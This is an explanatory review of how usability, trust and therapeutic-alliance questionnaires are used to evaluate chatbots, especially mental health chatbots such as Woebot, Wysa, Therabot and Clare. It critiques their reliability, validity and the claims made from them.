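Suppose the chatbot in the invented study is LLM-based. It replies at once, writes warmly and remembers what students told it earlier. A student who has had panic attacks on the bus asks what to do, and the chatbot suggests giving up buses. When the student panics in a lecture, it suggests staying at home and watching the recording. The student feels better immediately. A CBT therapist would usually work towards getting the student back on the bus and into lectures, because avoiding a feared place tends to keep the fear going.

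If the student thinks this is good advice, they will agree that the replies were useful, felt accurate and met their requirements, so none of these scales will detect the problem. The chatbot may even score higher than one that suggested taking the bus for one stop.

A student who has begun to doubt the chatbot's advice could record that doubt only if an item allowed for it. The table shows the result if such a student gave the most relevant item the worst possible answer and every other item the best.

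| Scale | Item closest to the quality of the advice | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| SUS | Would like to use it often | 90 out of 100 |
| CUQ | Replies were useful | 94 out of 100 |
| BUS-11 | Replies felt accurate | 91 out of 100, if rescaled |
| UMUX-LITE | Capabilities meet requirements | 50 out of 100 |
| ASAQ, long | "Always gives good advice" | 1 for trust, from −3 to 3 |
| ASAQ, short | Can rely on the agent | −3 for trust, from −3 to 3 |

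On the three longest single-score scales, the complaint barely changes the average. The SUS has no item about it, so the doubt shows up only as less wish to use the chatbot. The UMUX-LITE score changes sharply because one of its two items covers the complaint, but a reader couldn't tell from a score of 50 whether the advice was bad or the app lacked a feature. The doubt might register in CASUX's practicality and proficiency dimensions, while in the User Experience Questionnaire it could affect only the student's general impression.

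The ASAQ works best because it has a separate trust score and its long version includes an item about the problem itself. The short version omits that item. "I can rely on the chatbot" is a reasonable substitute, but a student might agree with it only because the chatbot is available at any hour.

Evidence suggests that SUS scores depend on more than a product's performance. Sauro found that people who looked at a website for five seconds gave SUS scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had spent ten minutes on two tasks, and that SUS scores predicted only about 10% of task performance. Findings about websites may not apply to conversations, but if first impressions count for as much with chatbots, a neat screen and a friendly greeting could largely determine the score before the chatbot gives any advice.

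Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, had five specialists spend two weeks with a chatbot that turns written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, which the specialists were able to judge. They found that long descriptions tended to produce diagrams with parts of the process missing. The mean CUQ score was 67.2, just under the researchers' benchmark of 68, and the item on useful replies averaged 3.8 out of 5. The problem was much clearer on a separate trust scale, where the mean was 48.8 out of 100 and the rating for reliability was 1.8 out of 5. Five people can't establish a general pattern, but these five gave the chatbot a close to average usability score even though they knew its output was flawed.

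The same specialists said that people without their training would need better output than specialists do, because they can't readily spot the errors. Most users of a mental health chatbot are in that position. The ASAQ partly addresses this with a second wording for people who have watched someone else use the agent. A psychologist could read the student's conversation and rate whether the chatbot "always gives good advice". That rating would probably reflect the problem, but it would measure a professional's judgement of the chatbot rather than the student's experience.

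## What makes a scale valid for comparing chatbots

Suppose two groups of users rate two chatbots on the same ten-item scale, and one chatbot averages five points more. That chatbot may be better, or the scale may give erratic scores, measure something other than its title suggests, or work differently in the two groups. A paper may cover all of this with one phrase, such as "the scale was reliable (α = 0.87)", but that figure only concerns whether the scores are erratic.

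### Consistent answers

The α is Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to a scale's items go together. It depends on the correlations between items. A correlation of 1 means that the answers to two items rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that one falls as the other rises. If k is the number of items and r the average correlation between pairs of them, standardised alpha is

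α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With an average correlation of 0.4 between items, a three-item scale has an alpha of 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.67 and a ten-item scale has an alpha of 4 ÷ 4.6 = 0.87. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.7, so only the longer scale passes, although the items are equally related in both. The longer scale is more consistent because random slips on single items partly cancel out in the total, but its higher alpha doesn't mean that anyone chose the items better. Three items would need an average correlation of 0.69 to reach 0.87.

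A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single quality. A ten-item scale might have five items about ease of use and five about trust, with correlations of 0.6 between items on the same topic and 0.1 between items on different topics. There are 20 same-topic pairs and 25 different-topic pairs, so the average correlation is (20 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.1) ÷ 45 = 0.32, and alpha is 0.83. Yet the total scores for ease of use and trust would correlate at only about 0.15.

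Researchers measure test-retest reliability by giving the same people the same scale twice, some time apart, and correlating the two sets of scores. Rafikova and Voronin (2025), in *Evaluating Chatbot usability*, tested a Russian version of the BOT Usability Scale (BUS-11) this way. Of their 207 participants, 98 answered again after one to two months, and the correlation was 0.83. This is high for such a long gap, though the people who agreed to answer twice may have had more settled opinions than the rest.

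A low retest correlation is harder to interpret. The company may have updated its language model between the two dates, or people may have discovered after a month that the chatbot repeats itself. A good scale should give a different score in either case. Researchers call this ability to detect real change "responsiveness" and rarely provide evidence of it. Jabir and colleagues found some evidence of quality for 96 instruments used in studies of mental health chatbots. Of these, 82 had reliability figures but only eight had evidence of responsiveness.

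### The right quality

To judge a scale's validity, researchers usually look for three types of evidence.

Content validity is how well a scale's items cover the construct it is meant to measure. A trust scale for a mental health chatbot would lack it if its items covered accuracy and politeness but not confidentiality. No statistic calculated from the responses can reveal this gap, because respondents were never asked about confidentiality. Researchers therefore ask experts and users to judge the items before collecting any scores.

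Construct validity is the extent to which a scale's scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. A usability score should correlate strongly with other usability scores and weakly with unrelated qualities. In the Russian study, the BUS-11 correlated at 0.85 with the two-item UMUX-LITE and at only 0.12 with satisfaction with life. Rafikova and Voronin take both results as support for the scale, but the second is weak evidence because few people would expect usability scores to track life satisfaction. The BUS-11 also correlated about equally (0.73) with measures of how practical the chatbot seemed and how stimulating and appealing it seemed. This could happen if people mostly reported how much they liked the chatbot, whatever the item was about. If two items rank people almost as eleven do, the longer scale is useful mainly for its separate parts.

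Criterion validity is how well scores agree with something that matters outside the questionnaire. If people rate how much they want to use a chatbot again, researchers can check the app's logs a month later to see whether the people with high scores came back.

A scale can be very reliable without being valid. Suppose a researcher writes three items, on whether the chatbot was friendly, polite and pleasant, and calls the result "trust". If the items correlate at 0.7, alpha is 0.88, and people might well give the same answers two weeks later. But the scale measures how much users like the chatbot, which is different from trust. A user may like a chatbot a lot and still not tell it about suicidal thoughts, for fear of who might read the conversation.

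*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire that language models filled in about their own personalities, which Contreras built from patterns in the models' own answers. The answers were highly consistent and formed the same five groups when Contreras repeated the analysis, but they generally failed to predict how human observers rated the models' behaviour.

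### How many things the BOT Usability Scale measures

Researchers use factor analysis to work out how many separate qualities a set of items measures. They start with the correlations between all pairs of items and look for groups of items that correlate with one another. In the ten-item example, they would find one group for ease of use and another for trust. They take each group as a sign of an underlying quality, called a factor, and an item's loading is the strength of its link to that factor. Researchers have to decide how many factors to keep, and they name the factors by reading the items.

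Researchers use exploratory analysis to find the groups in the data, and confirmatory analysis to test whether the data fit groups they set out in advance. The confirmatory test should use new people, because a structure found in one set of answers will fit those same answers fairly well.

The number of factors in the BUS varies between studies. Borsci and colleagues originally found five, one for each topic the scale covers. Wermter (2023), in *Conversational agents*, a student thesis, mentions later work by Borsci and Schmettow that found only four. In another student project, *Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agents*, 58 people sorted the eleven items into groups that made sense to them, and 47 of the results were usable. The groups were close to both the four-factor and the five-factor version, and the project's final version had four factors, one of them with two parts. The Russian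 study then found three, using only nine items. Of the other translations, one had three factors and another had five.

These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the disagreement is partly about whether a single item should count as a factor. When Rafikova and Voronin ran an exploratory analysis with five factors, the eleven items fell into the same five groups as in the original. But privacy and waiting time had only one item each, and you can't measure what items have in common from a single item. The researchers dropped those two items, which left the three larger groups.

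The evidence against five factors is also weak. In the confirmatory analysis, the misfit statistic printed for the five-factor model is more than 250 times the one for the three-factor model, which looks more like a failed computation than a poor fit. The three-factor model did fit acceptably, but the researchers tested it on the same 207 people whose answers had suggested it. (Readers should also ignore the "standardised alpha" of 0.94 in the paper. It uses correlations between each item and the total, which are higher than those between items. The ordinary alpha is 0.81.)

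Rafikova and Voronin suggest that Russian users care more about the conversation and less about privacy than western Europeans, or that people expect different things from generative chatbots than from customer-service ones. The study can't separate these explanations. The wording also changed, with an item about whether the chatbot was easy to find becoming one about whether access was "simple and convenient".

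Dropping the privacy item from a scale for mental health chatbots would be a mistake, even if its factor loading is low. It would be better to add more privacy items and report them as a separate score, so that high ratings for fast replies can't offset users' worries about who can read their messages.

### A human inventory applied to chatbots

Changing what a scale rates can disrupt it more than changing its language. Dregger and colleagues developed a questionnaire about chatbot personality in three experiments with 395 people in total. In the third, 135 people chatted with a chatbot that helped them decide whether emails were fraudulent, then rated it on the new questionnaire and on a short form of the Big Five Inventory, which psychologists use to measure five human traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. The short form has six items for each trait.

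Its alpha was 0.25 for extraversion, between 0.42 and 0.46 for three other traits, and 0.53 for openness. By the formula above, an alpha of 0.25 from six items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.05, so a person's answer to one extraversion item barely predicted their answer to another. Factor analysis produced groups that mixed items from four traits, and the researchers could not interpret them.

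Rewriting the items for language models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dregger and colleagues cite work by Zierahn and others on inventories adapted this way. Experts judged the adapted items suitable, so content validity had improved, but the five-trait structure still didn't appear in the models' answers.

The new questionnaire did better among the same 135 people, with alphas from 0.74 to 0.93 for its main dimensions. But the comparison favours it, because the researchers grouped its items according to these people's answers, while they scored the human inventory by its original traits. The new questionnaire's factor structure also varied between experiments. The first (172 people) gave six factors, the second (88 people) gave no stable factors, and the third gave seven. Conscientiousness appeared only in the first and honesty only in the third. Some of that variation is probably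 due to chance, because the samples were small.

Comparing scores between two groups of people or two kinds of target requires measurement invariance, meaning that the scale works the same way for both. Researchers usually test first that the items form the same factors in both groups, then that the loadings match, and then that people with the same level of the quality give the same answers on average. A comparison of mean scores needs all three. The human inventory's items did not form its five traits even when people rated only chatbots, so it would make little sense to say that a chatbot scored higher on agreeableness than a person. Comparisons between users' bonds with chatbots and clients' bonds with therapists also require invariance.

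A lack of invariance can also distort comparisons between users. On the System Usability Scale (SUS), the median score for health chatbots was about 14 points lower among older adults than among other adults. Suppose older people answer "I would need technical help" one point less favourably than younger people who found the chatbot equally easy, because they expect to need help with any software. This lowers their score by 2.5 points. The same difference on four items would account for 10 of the 14 points, and a designer might spend months trying to fix a gap that the chatbot mostly did not cause. Testing for invariance generally takes hundreds of people in each group, far more than most chatbot studies have.

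### Ranking people and ranking chatbots

In *The Designometricon*, Schmettow (2026) recalls reviewing a paper about rating scales for the comfort of school chairs. The study had followed the usual steps and recruited plenty of people, but they had all sat on the same chair, so the data could not show whether the scales would separate a good chair from a bad one.

In the preprint *The Designometric Perspective and the Psychometric Fallacy* (2025), Schmettow and Simone Borsci, who both worked on the BUS, call this mistake the psychometric fallacy. They argue that psychologists developed their methods to compare people, for instance to find out who is more depressed. Developers of user experience scales mostly want to compare designs, such as websites or chatbots. To show that a scale can rank things of some kind, researchers have to try it on many of those things, as they would try an intelligence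 test on many people.

Each answer belongs to a person, an item and a design, so the data have three dimensions, but standard software for alpha and factor analysis needs a two-dimensional table. Researchers can average over designs, which leaves a table of people by items, or over people, which leaves a table of designs by items. If they use the table of people by items, alpha measures how consistently the items separate generous raters from critical ones, so it could be excellent even if the scale can't rank designs at all.

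In this invented example, three people rate three chatbots from 1 to 5 on two items. The first number in each cell is for "easy to use" and the second for "helpful".

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C | Average for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 4.0, 4.3 |
| Ben | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 3.0, 3.3 |
| Cal | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2.0, 2.3 |
| Average for the chatbot | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | |

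In the right-hand column, Ann is generous on both items and Cal is harsh on both, so the items have a correlation of 1 and an alpha of 1. In the bottom row, the correlation and alpha are both 0 because a chatbot's rating for ease doesn't predict its rating for helpfulness. Adding the items together would give A and B the same score, 3.5, and hide that one is easier and the other more helpful. A researcher who had tested only chatbot A would have found only the alpha of 1.

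*The designometric perspective and the psychometric fallacies*, a draft chapter on the same argument, includes a larger simulation with 20 people who differ a lot in how readily they call something cool and 20 designs that barely differ in coolness. Alpha is 0.92 for people and 0.07 for designs.

The draft then reanalyses eight existing scales, using data from earlier experiments in which people looked briefly at pictures of home pages or robot faces and answered one item at a time.

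| Scale | Alpha for people | Alpha for designs |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Hedonism | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Eeriness | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Usability | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Stimulation | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Identity | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Attractiveness | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Credibility | 0.43 | 0.54 |

All eight scales were more consistent for designs than for people, the opposite of the simulation's result. Three were still below 0.7 for designs, including the attractiveness scale from the User Experience Questionnaire. According to the draft, that questionnaire's basic testing consisted of six studies with one design each. The attractiveness scale's low figure may partly reflect a lack of data. Based on the draft's counts, each design had about four answers per attractiveness item, between one and two per item on the credibility, identity and stimulation scales, and 14 or more on the other four scales.

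The choice of table also changed which items looked good. Two identity items were among the best for separating people and among the worst for separating designs. Theory predicts three factors for the combined identity, stimulation and credibility scales, but the researchers found five in the table of designs and one in the table of people. A scale developer working from the table of people could therefore keep the wrong items and discard useful ones. The draft suggests this may be why the BUS-11 ended up with only one item on privacy.

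If a scale separates different chatbot designs, that is evidence that it can compare chatbots, whatever data its developers used to calculate alpha. The SUS and the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire both have some evidence of this kind. In the second experiment by Dregger and colleagues, people watched a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return. The version built to be unhelpful scored about 2 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others scored between 3.7 and 4.3. This shows that people's ratings responded to the difference, even without a sample of 50 chatbots. The reanalysis also supports this argument, since researchers who reported alpha for people had, if anything, understated their scales' reliability. Sometimes the differences between people are the ones of interest, as when a clinic wants to know which patients distrust its chatbot.

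This reply works for large differences between designs, but less well for two competent chatbots built on similar language models. The chatbots may differ as little as the designs in the simulation, while their users differ as much as any other people. Pictures of home pages vary enormously and take a second to judge, so they are a poor guide to that case. The fallacy also matters in small studies of one chatbot. Alpha calculated from the twenty students' answers in the invented study would describe how consistently the students differed from one another, but it would not help anyone decide whether the chatbot's score of 75 was better than another chatbot's 70.

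Testing a scale on many chatbots takes a lot of time when each conversation lasts twenty minutes, but no participant has to try them all. *The designometric perspective and the psychometric fallacies* proposes that, with 100 designs, each person could rate a different set of ten. Borsci and colleagues did something similar with ten chatbots, having each volunteer try five. Researchers could also create dozens of versions of an LLM-based chatbot by changing the instructions to one model, though these versions might differ less than real products do.

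### Home-made, shortened and translated questionnaires

Many chatbot studies use questionnaires that nobody has tested on either people or chatbot designs. In the papers that Jabir and colleagues reviewed, only 12 of the 75 measures of user experience came with evidence of validity. Of the 75, 54 were based on users' own reports, so at most about 22% of those self-report measures had such evidence. Across all types of measure, 107 had none, and researchers had created or adapted 95 of those for their own study.

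The standard was also low, since a measure needed only one reliability coefficient to count as supported. Perrig makes a similar complaint in the dissertation *Measuring and Understanding UX*, that researchers don't always know the quality of user experience scales in general or check it again.

Adapting a tested scale is safer than writing a new one, but the original evidence may not apply to the adapted version. Shortening a scale usually lowers its reliability. If the average correlation between items is 0.4, cutting ten items to four reduces alpha from 0.87 to 0.73. The extra random error makes effects look smaller. The measured effect size is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true effect of d = 0.5 would appear as about 0.47 with ten items and 0.43 with four.

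In *Effects of a Chatbot-Based Intervention on Stress and Health-Related Parameters*, Schillings, Meißner and colleagues (2024) used a ten-item stress scale to select 118 people for a trial of a rule-based chatbot called ELME, then measured changes in stress with the four-item version. They found no significant effect on stress. The four-item version is established and may not explain this result, but it made a modest effect harder to detect.

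Removing part of a scale can lower its reliability more than the formula predicts, because the remaining items may not correlate well with one another. In their third experiment, Dregger and colleagues left out one part of a published trust scale because they had not measured the quality it covered. The remaining items had an alpha of 0.45. They reported this and excluded the scale from their analysis.

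Even careful translation can change a scale. For the Russian BUS-11, two psychologists and two language specialists translated the items into Russian and back into English, and then nine students discussed the result, which led to seven changes. The item about finding the chatbot still ended up with a different meaning. By contrast, Schillings and colleagues measured ELME's usability with their own German translation of an 18-item questionnaire, and their methods section gives no reliability figure for it. The mean score of 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 7, where lower is better, seems good, but readers can't safely compare it with scores from the English version.

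Readers can allow for changes like these only if they know about them. In 2020 the psychologists Jessica Flake and Eiko Fried introduced the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions that cast doubt on a measure's validity and therefore on a study's conclusions. They were especially concerned about choices that researchers leave out of their papers, whether through carelessness, ignorance or a wish for better results. A researcher who is willing to drop up to two items from a ten-item scale can calculate 56 different scores from the same answers (one with all ten items, ten with nine and 45 with eight). If the paper reports only the most favourable score, readers will see no sign that there was a choice. Flake and Fried ask researchers to define their construct, explain why and how they chose the measure, describe how they scored it, and disclose any changes to it or any items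 they wrote for the study.

A home-made item can be useful if the researcher prints its exact wording and reports how many people gave each answer. For example, none of the usability scales includes the question "Did the chatbot ever suggest something you thought would make things worse?" A researcher who adds it will learn something about a mental health chatbot that the SUS can't measure.

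## Ratings of the bond between user and chatbot

Researchers often measure whether people feel that a chatbot understands them or is on their side by adapting questionnaires that psychologists wrote for clients of human therapists. Usability scores don't measure this. Researchers have long studied the relationship between client and therapist, and *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients. Chatbot makers have also adopted these questionnaires, and some use them to make bold claims. Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study*, for example, describes users' bond with Woebot as "comparable to that achieved between patients and human therapists".

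### Twelve items written for clients of therapists

The short revised form of the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI-SR) has 12 items, four each on goals, tasks and the bond. Goals are what the client wants to change, tasks are what client and therapist do about it, and the bond is the liking and respect between them. Clients rate each item from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), and researchers average the ratings across all 12 items or within each part.

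Researchers usually adapt the inventory by replacing only the word "therapist" with the chatbot's name, which produces items such as "I believe Woebot likes me." Darcy, Daniels and colleagues used this wording to study Woebot in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (2021), and Beatty, Malik and colleagues used it to study Wysa, a similar app, in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (2022). The table gives the average answer to each item.

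| Part | Item, in short | Woebot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Clearer about how I might change | 2.53 | 2.92 |
| Task | New ways of looking at my problem | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Task | What I do here will help me change | 3.28 | 3.62 |
| Task | We are working on my problem the right way | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Goal | We set goals together | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Goal | We work towards goals we both agreed | 3.54 | 3.77 |
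| Goal | We agree on what I should work on | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Goal | We understand which changes would be good for me | 3.12 | 3.51 |
| Bond | It likes me | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| Bond | We respect each other | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| Bond | It appreciates me | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| Bond | It cares about me even when it disapproves | 3.54 | 3.86 |

Users of both chatbots gave their highest average rating to the item on mutual respect and their lowest to the item on being clearer about how to change. The four task items averaged 2.99 for Woebot and 3.33 for Wysa, compared with 3.84 and 3.98 for the four bond items. Users were more willing to agree that the chatbot liked and respected them than that it was helping them change. Both papers compare the chatbots with human therapy on the bond items alone, where the chatbots scored highest.

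Three of the bond items are about the chatbot's feelings towards the user. Both chatbots used replies that people had written in advance, so a literal-minded user might enjoy the conversations and still answer 1 to "likes me", while another might answer 5 because the messages are friendly. The inventory includes no guidance on which answer is right, because the people who wrote it never expected the question.

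Other scales avoid some of this awkwardness. The Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) has 25 items adapted for health apps, covering bond, partnership, confidence, openness and the client's initiative. The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire, designed for chatbots and robots, has its own items on alliance. But researchers have not yet agreed on what an alliance with a chatbot consists of, according to *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*. Many trials of CBT chatbots don't measure alliance and report satisfaction or usability instead, as *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* notes.

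Studies often measure satisfaction with the eight-item Client Satisfaction Questionnaire (CSQ-8), which comes from the evaluation of health services. Users rate, among other things, the quality of the service, how far it met their needs and whether they would recommend it to a friend. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 8 to 32. A person can be satisfied with a chatbot without feeling any bond with it. Satisfied users may also have had bad experiences, which is why Schillings, Meissner and colleagues (2023), in *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters*, planned to ask about negative effects separately.

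Perceived-empathy scales measure whether people felt listened to and understood. One of them, the Consultation and Relational Empathy measure, has ten items on which patients rate a doctor from poor to excellent. Some chatbot researchers just ask for a mark out of ten. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites a study by Kang and Hong in which users gave a chatbot built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, about 8.7 out of 10 for empathy. These ratings show how the replies came across to users, but not whether the chatbot correctly identified what was troubling them.

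### Woebot and Wysa

Darcy and colleagues, all of whom worked for Woebot Health, used records from adults who registered for the app in two periods between November 2019 and August 2020. A few days after registration, the WAI-SR and a two-item depression screen appeared inside the chat, so users rated Woebot while chatting with it. Of 177,212 eligible users, 36,070 (20%) completed both within five days of first using the app. This study more than doubled the average sample size in the review by Gong and colleagues.

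The average score was 3.36 for the whole inventory and 3.84 for the bond. Darcy and colleagues described the bond score as comparable to published averages of 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT, but did not test the differences statistically. The limitations they listed included the lack of a direct comparison group and their own role in developing the app.

Later coverage left out some of these cautions. The trade publication HIT Consultant (2021) reported that the bond appeared "non-inferior" to one with a human therapist. The term means no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the study had no such margin. The article also reported that the bond did not appear to diminish over time, but the published analysis used only one rating per person, all from the first five days.

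Woebot Health retired the app on 30 June 2025, as *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (HLTH, 2025) had announced. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (*What happened to Woebot?*, 2025) that it did so because meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing authorisation was costly and difficult. The company had also declined to share the study's data, so outside researchers cannot reanalyse the ratings or collect new ones from the public app.

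Two of the Wysa study's four authors worked for Wysa. In December 2021, the app invited 67,215 new users to take part. The final sample was 1,205 people who agreed, answered the questions within five days of installing the app and had raised scores for anxiety or depression. That is 1.8% of those invited, though some of the rest may have answered and had scores too low to qualify. Three days later, 226 people rated Wysa again, about 0.3% of those invited.

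The average for the whole inventory was 3.64 at the first rating and 3.75 at the second. Beatty and colleagues found no significant change, yet they write in their abstract that the scores "improved over time". The first average covers all 1,205 people, while the second covers only the 226 who answered again. If those 226 had given higher ratings than the rest from the start, the average would rise even if nobody changed their rating.

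In March 2025 Wysa announced a merger with April Health, which provides mental health care through family doctors' practices, and later that year Wysa bought a physical therapy company. The 2021 ratings came only from people using the free chatbot, so they may not apply to a service in which patients also see specialists.

### Therabot and newer chatbots

The best-known study of an LLM-based therapy chatbot is the Therabot trial, which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published in 2025. They built Therabot by fine-tuning a language model on therapy dialogues prepared by experts. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot,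 and they could then continue without prompts for another four weeks. Seven people dropped out.

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, reports that after four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. The Therabot group passed five points, a common threshold for a meaningful change, but people on the waiting list improved too, so about 3.5 points of the improvement can be credited to Therabot.

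Compared with the waiting list, the effect size for anxiety was d = 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. For weight concerns, it was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight. By the usual convention, both four-week effects are large, and the eight-week effect on anxiety is just below large. The eight-week effect on weight concerns is medium, but the estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 1.18.

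The waiting list was an easy comparison for Therabot to beat, because the people on it knew they were getting nothing. The Mental Elf adds that about 27% of participants were already in some other treatment and that the sample was highly educated. Staff also read Therabot's replies after they were sent. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth centre that built Therabot. The trial is good evidence that a supervised Therabot was better than waiting, but it can't show how Therabot compares with a therapist or how it would do without supervision.

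Therabot averaged 3.59 on the WAI-SR, which the centre describes as similar to outpatient psychotherapy. The standard deviation was 1.27, compared with 0.81 for Woebot and Wysa, so users disagreed more about Therabot. On a seven-point scale, users gave Therabot 6.42 for ease of use but 4.90 for similarity to a real therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) nevertheless announced that people could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree "comparable to working with a mental health professional". As of August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, as Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reported.

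A team at the Charité hospital in Berlin has since followed users of Clare, an LLM-based chatbot that people can text or talk to by phone. The company that owns Clare had no access to the research data. In the baseline study, *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, the average WAI-SR score was 3.76 after three to five days. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) then examined whether the alliance lasted. Of 348 active users, 53 met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 for the eight-week one. Among the 53, the average WAI-SR score rose by 0.20, which could be due to chance. Among the 21, the average score on the seven-point mARM rose by 0.22 between weeks four and eight. Neither figure includes the 295 active users left out of the four-week analysis.

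The overall averages so far are 3.36 for Woebot, 3.64 for Wysa, 3.59 for Therabot and 3.76 for Clare. The two LLM-based chatbots, Therabot and Clare, are not well ahead on this inventory, even though they can respond to what a person has written. The studies differ in their users and timing, which could hide a real advantage. It's also possible that a friendly tone is enough to earn most of the points.

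### Is the bond "comparable" to one with a therapist?

The claim depends on the assumptions that the inventory measures the same thing for a chatbot and a therapist, that the people rating the chatbot are like those rating the therapist, that both groups answer at the same point in treatment, and that similar averages show equivalence.

A client can be right or wrong about whether a therapist respects them, but a chatbot may have no attitude toward the user to be right or wrong about. *A bridge, not a destination* raises the possibility that users project caring qualities onto the software, so that a high score reflects their imagination rather than a mutual relationship. A defender of the scores can reply that the inventory has only ever measured the client's impression. Clients can't see what a therapist feels either, so a therapist who is bored but polite may still score well.

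This reply can defend the claim that users have similar impressions of chatbots and therapists, but not that the relationships themselves are similar. Even the claim about impressions requires measurement invariance, meaning that the inventory works the same way for both, and neither the Woebot nor the Wysa paper reports a test of it. People may judge how respectful an app is by comparing it with other apps, where not nagging may be enough for a good rating, but compare a therapist with other people. A 4 for Woebot would then mean something different from a 4 for a therapist.

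The Woebot users differed from the people who rated human therapists. They had chosen a free-standing app, and 45% of them scored below the cutoff on the depression screen. The ratings of human therapists came from 88 outpatients in one study and 26 people in group CBT in another, which was a trial of treatment for chronic tinnitus. Such differences probably didn't matter much, because bond scores for Woebot were similar across groups of users. The average was 3.78 even among users with the highest possible depression score, and it ranged only from 3.67 to 3.96 across groups by age and gender. Missing ratings are a more serious problem. Four in five eligible Woebot users are absent from the results, and people who disliked the chatbot on the first day had little reason to stay and rate it. They could also delete the app more easily than clients can leave a therapist.

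The chatbot ratings came within five days of first use, while the therapy ratings that Darcy and colleagues cite came after two to eight weeks. A Woebot conversation took five to ten minutes, so some users may have had less than an hour of total contact. Supporters count this in the chatbot's favour because, if bonds grow with time, Woebot reached almost the same level in less time. But early ratings may also reflect novelty, which could wear off once the replies start to repeat. The follow-ups of Wysa and Clare show no decline, although they include only the people who stayed. Therabot's result is the most convincing on this point, because the trial lasted four weeks and lost few participants.

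Similar averages can also hide a real difference. The outpatients' average for the bond was 4.00, which is 0.16 higher than Woebot's. With only 88 outpatients and a standard deviation of 0.78, their average has a margin of error of about

2 × 0.78 ÷ √88 ≈ 0.17

The true gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from zero to a third of a point in the therapists' favour. Whether a third of a point matters depends on the margin, the largest shortfall that would still count as acceptable, which researchers should fix before they see the data. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) used a margin of 0.30 standard deviations for symptoms. On the bond scores, that would be 0.23 to 0.30 points, depending on whose standard deviation we use. Woebot's result would fail that test, but Wysa's would pass, since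 its average was only 0.02 lower than the outpatients' and the plausible shortfall is at most about 0.2.

So the arithmetic doesn't rule out equivalence, and it makes a very large gap on these items unlikely. But the result depends on which therapy study we use for comparison. Beatty and colleagues also cite bond averages of 3.60 from 24 people with depression in face-to-face therapy and 4.10 from 73 people whose treatment combined a therapist with online material. A chatbot that scores anywhere in that range will match some group of therapy clients. Clients also tend to rate therapists highly. *The psychometric properties and treatment outcomes associated with two measures* (2023) found that scores on short alliance measures bunched near the top of the scale. If good therapists score close to the maximum, excellent ones can't score much higher, and the gap between them and a chatbot will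 look smaller than it is.

### What a direct comparison would need

To compare the bonds properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people seeking help to a chatbot or a therapist and give both groups similar amounts of contact. Therabot's users spent about six hours with it in four weeks, more than most clients would spend with a therapist who saw them once a week. The Dartmouth centre calls for a comparison with in-person therapy that takes the same amount of time.

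The researchers would also need items that make sense for both groups, ratings on the same dates and answers from people who had stopped using the treatment. They would have to decide in advance how much lower the chatbot's ratings could be and still count as no worse. With a margin of 0.30 standard deviations, they would need answers from about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot was no worse, if the two were really equal. Testing whether the inventory works the same way in both groups would probably take more people.

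People may rate the same words differently if they know they are talking to software, which further complicates the comparison. Hlynsson and colleagues addressed this in a trial during a nine-week online CBT course for social anxiety, in which 176 people received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. Human therapists wrote the feedback for half of them. For the other half, a language model drafted it and a psychologist checked it but made no changes. The researchers told some people the truth about the source and misled the others, who had consented beforehand to possible deception.

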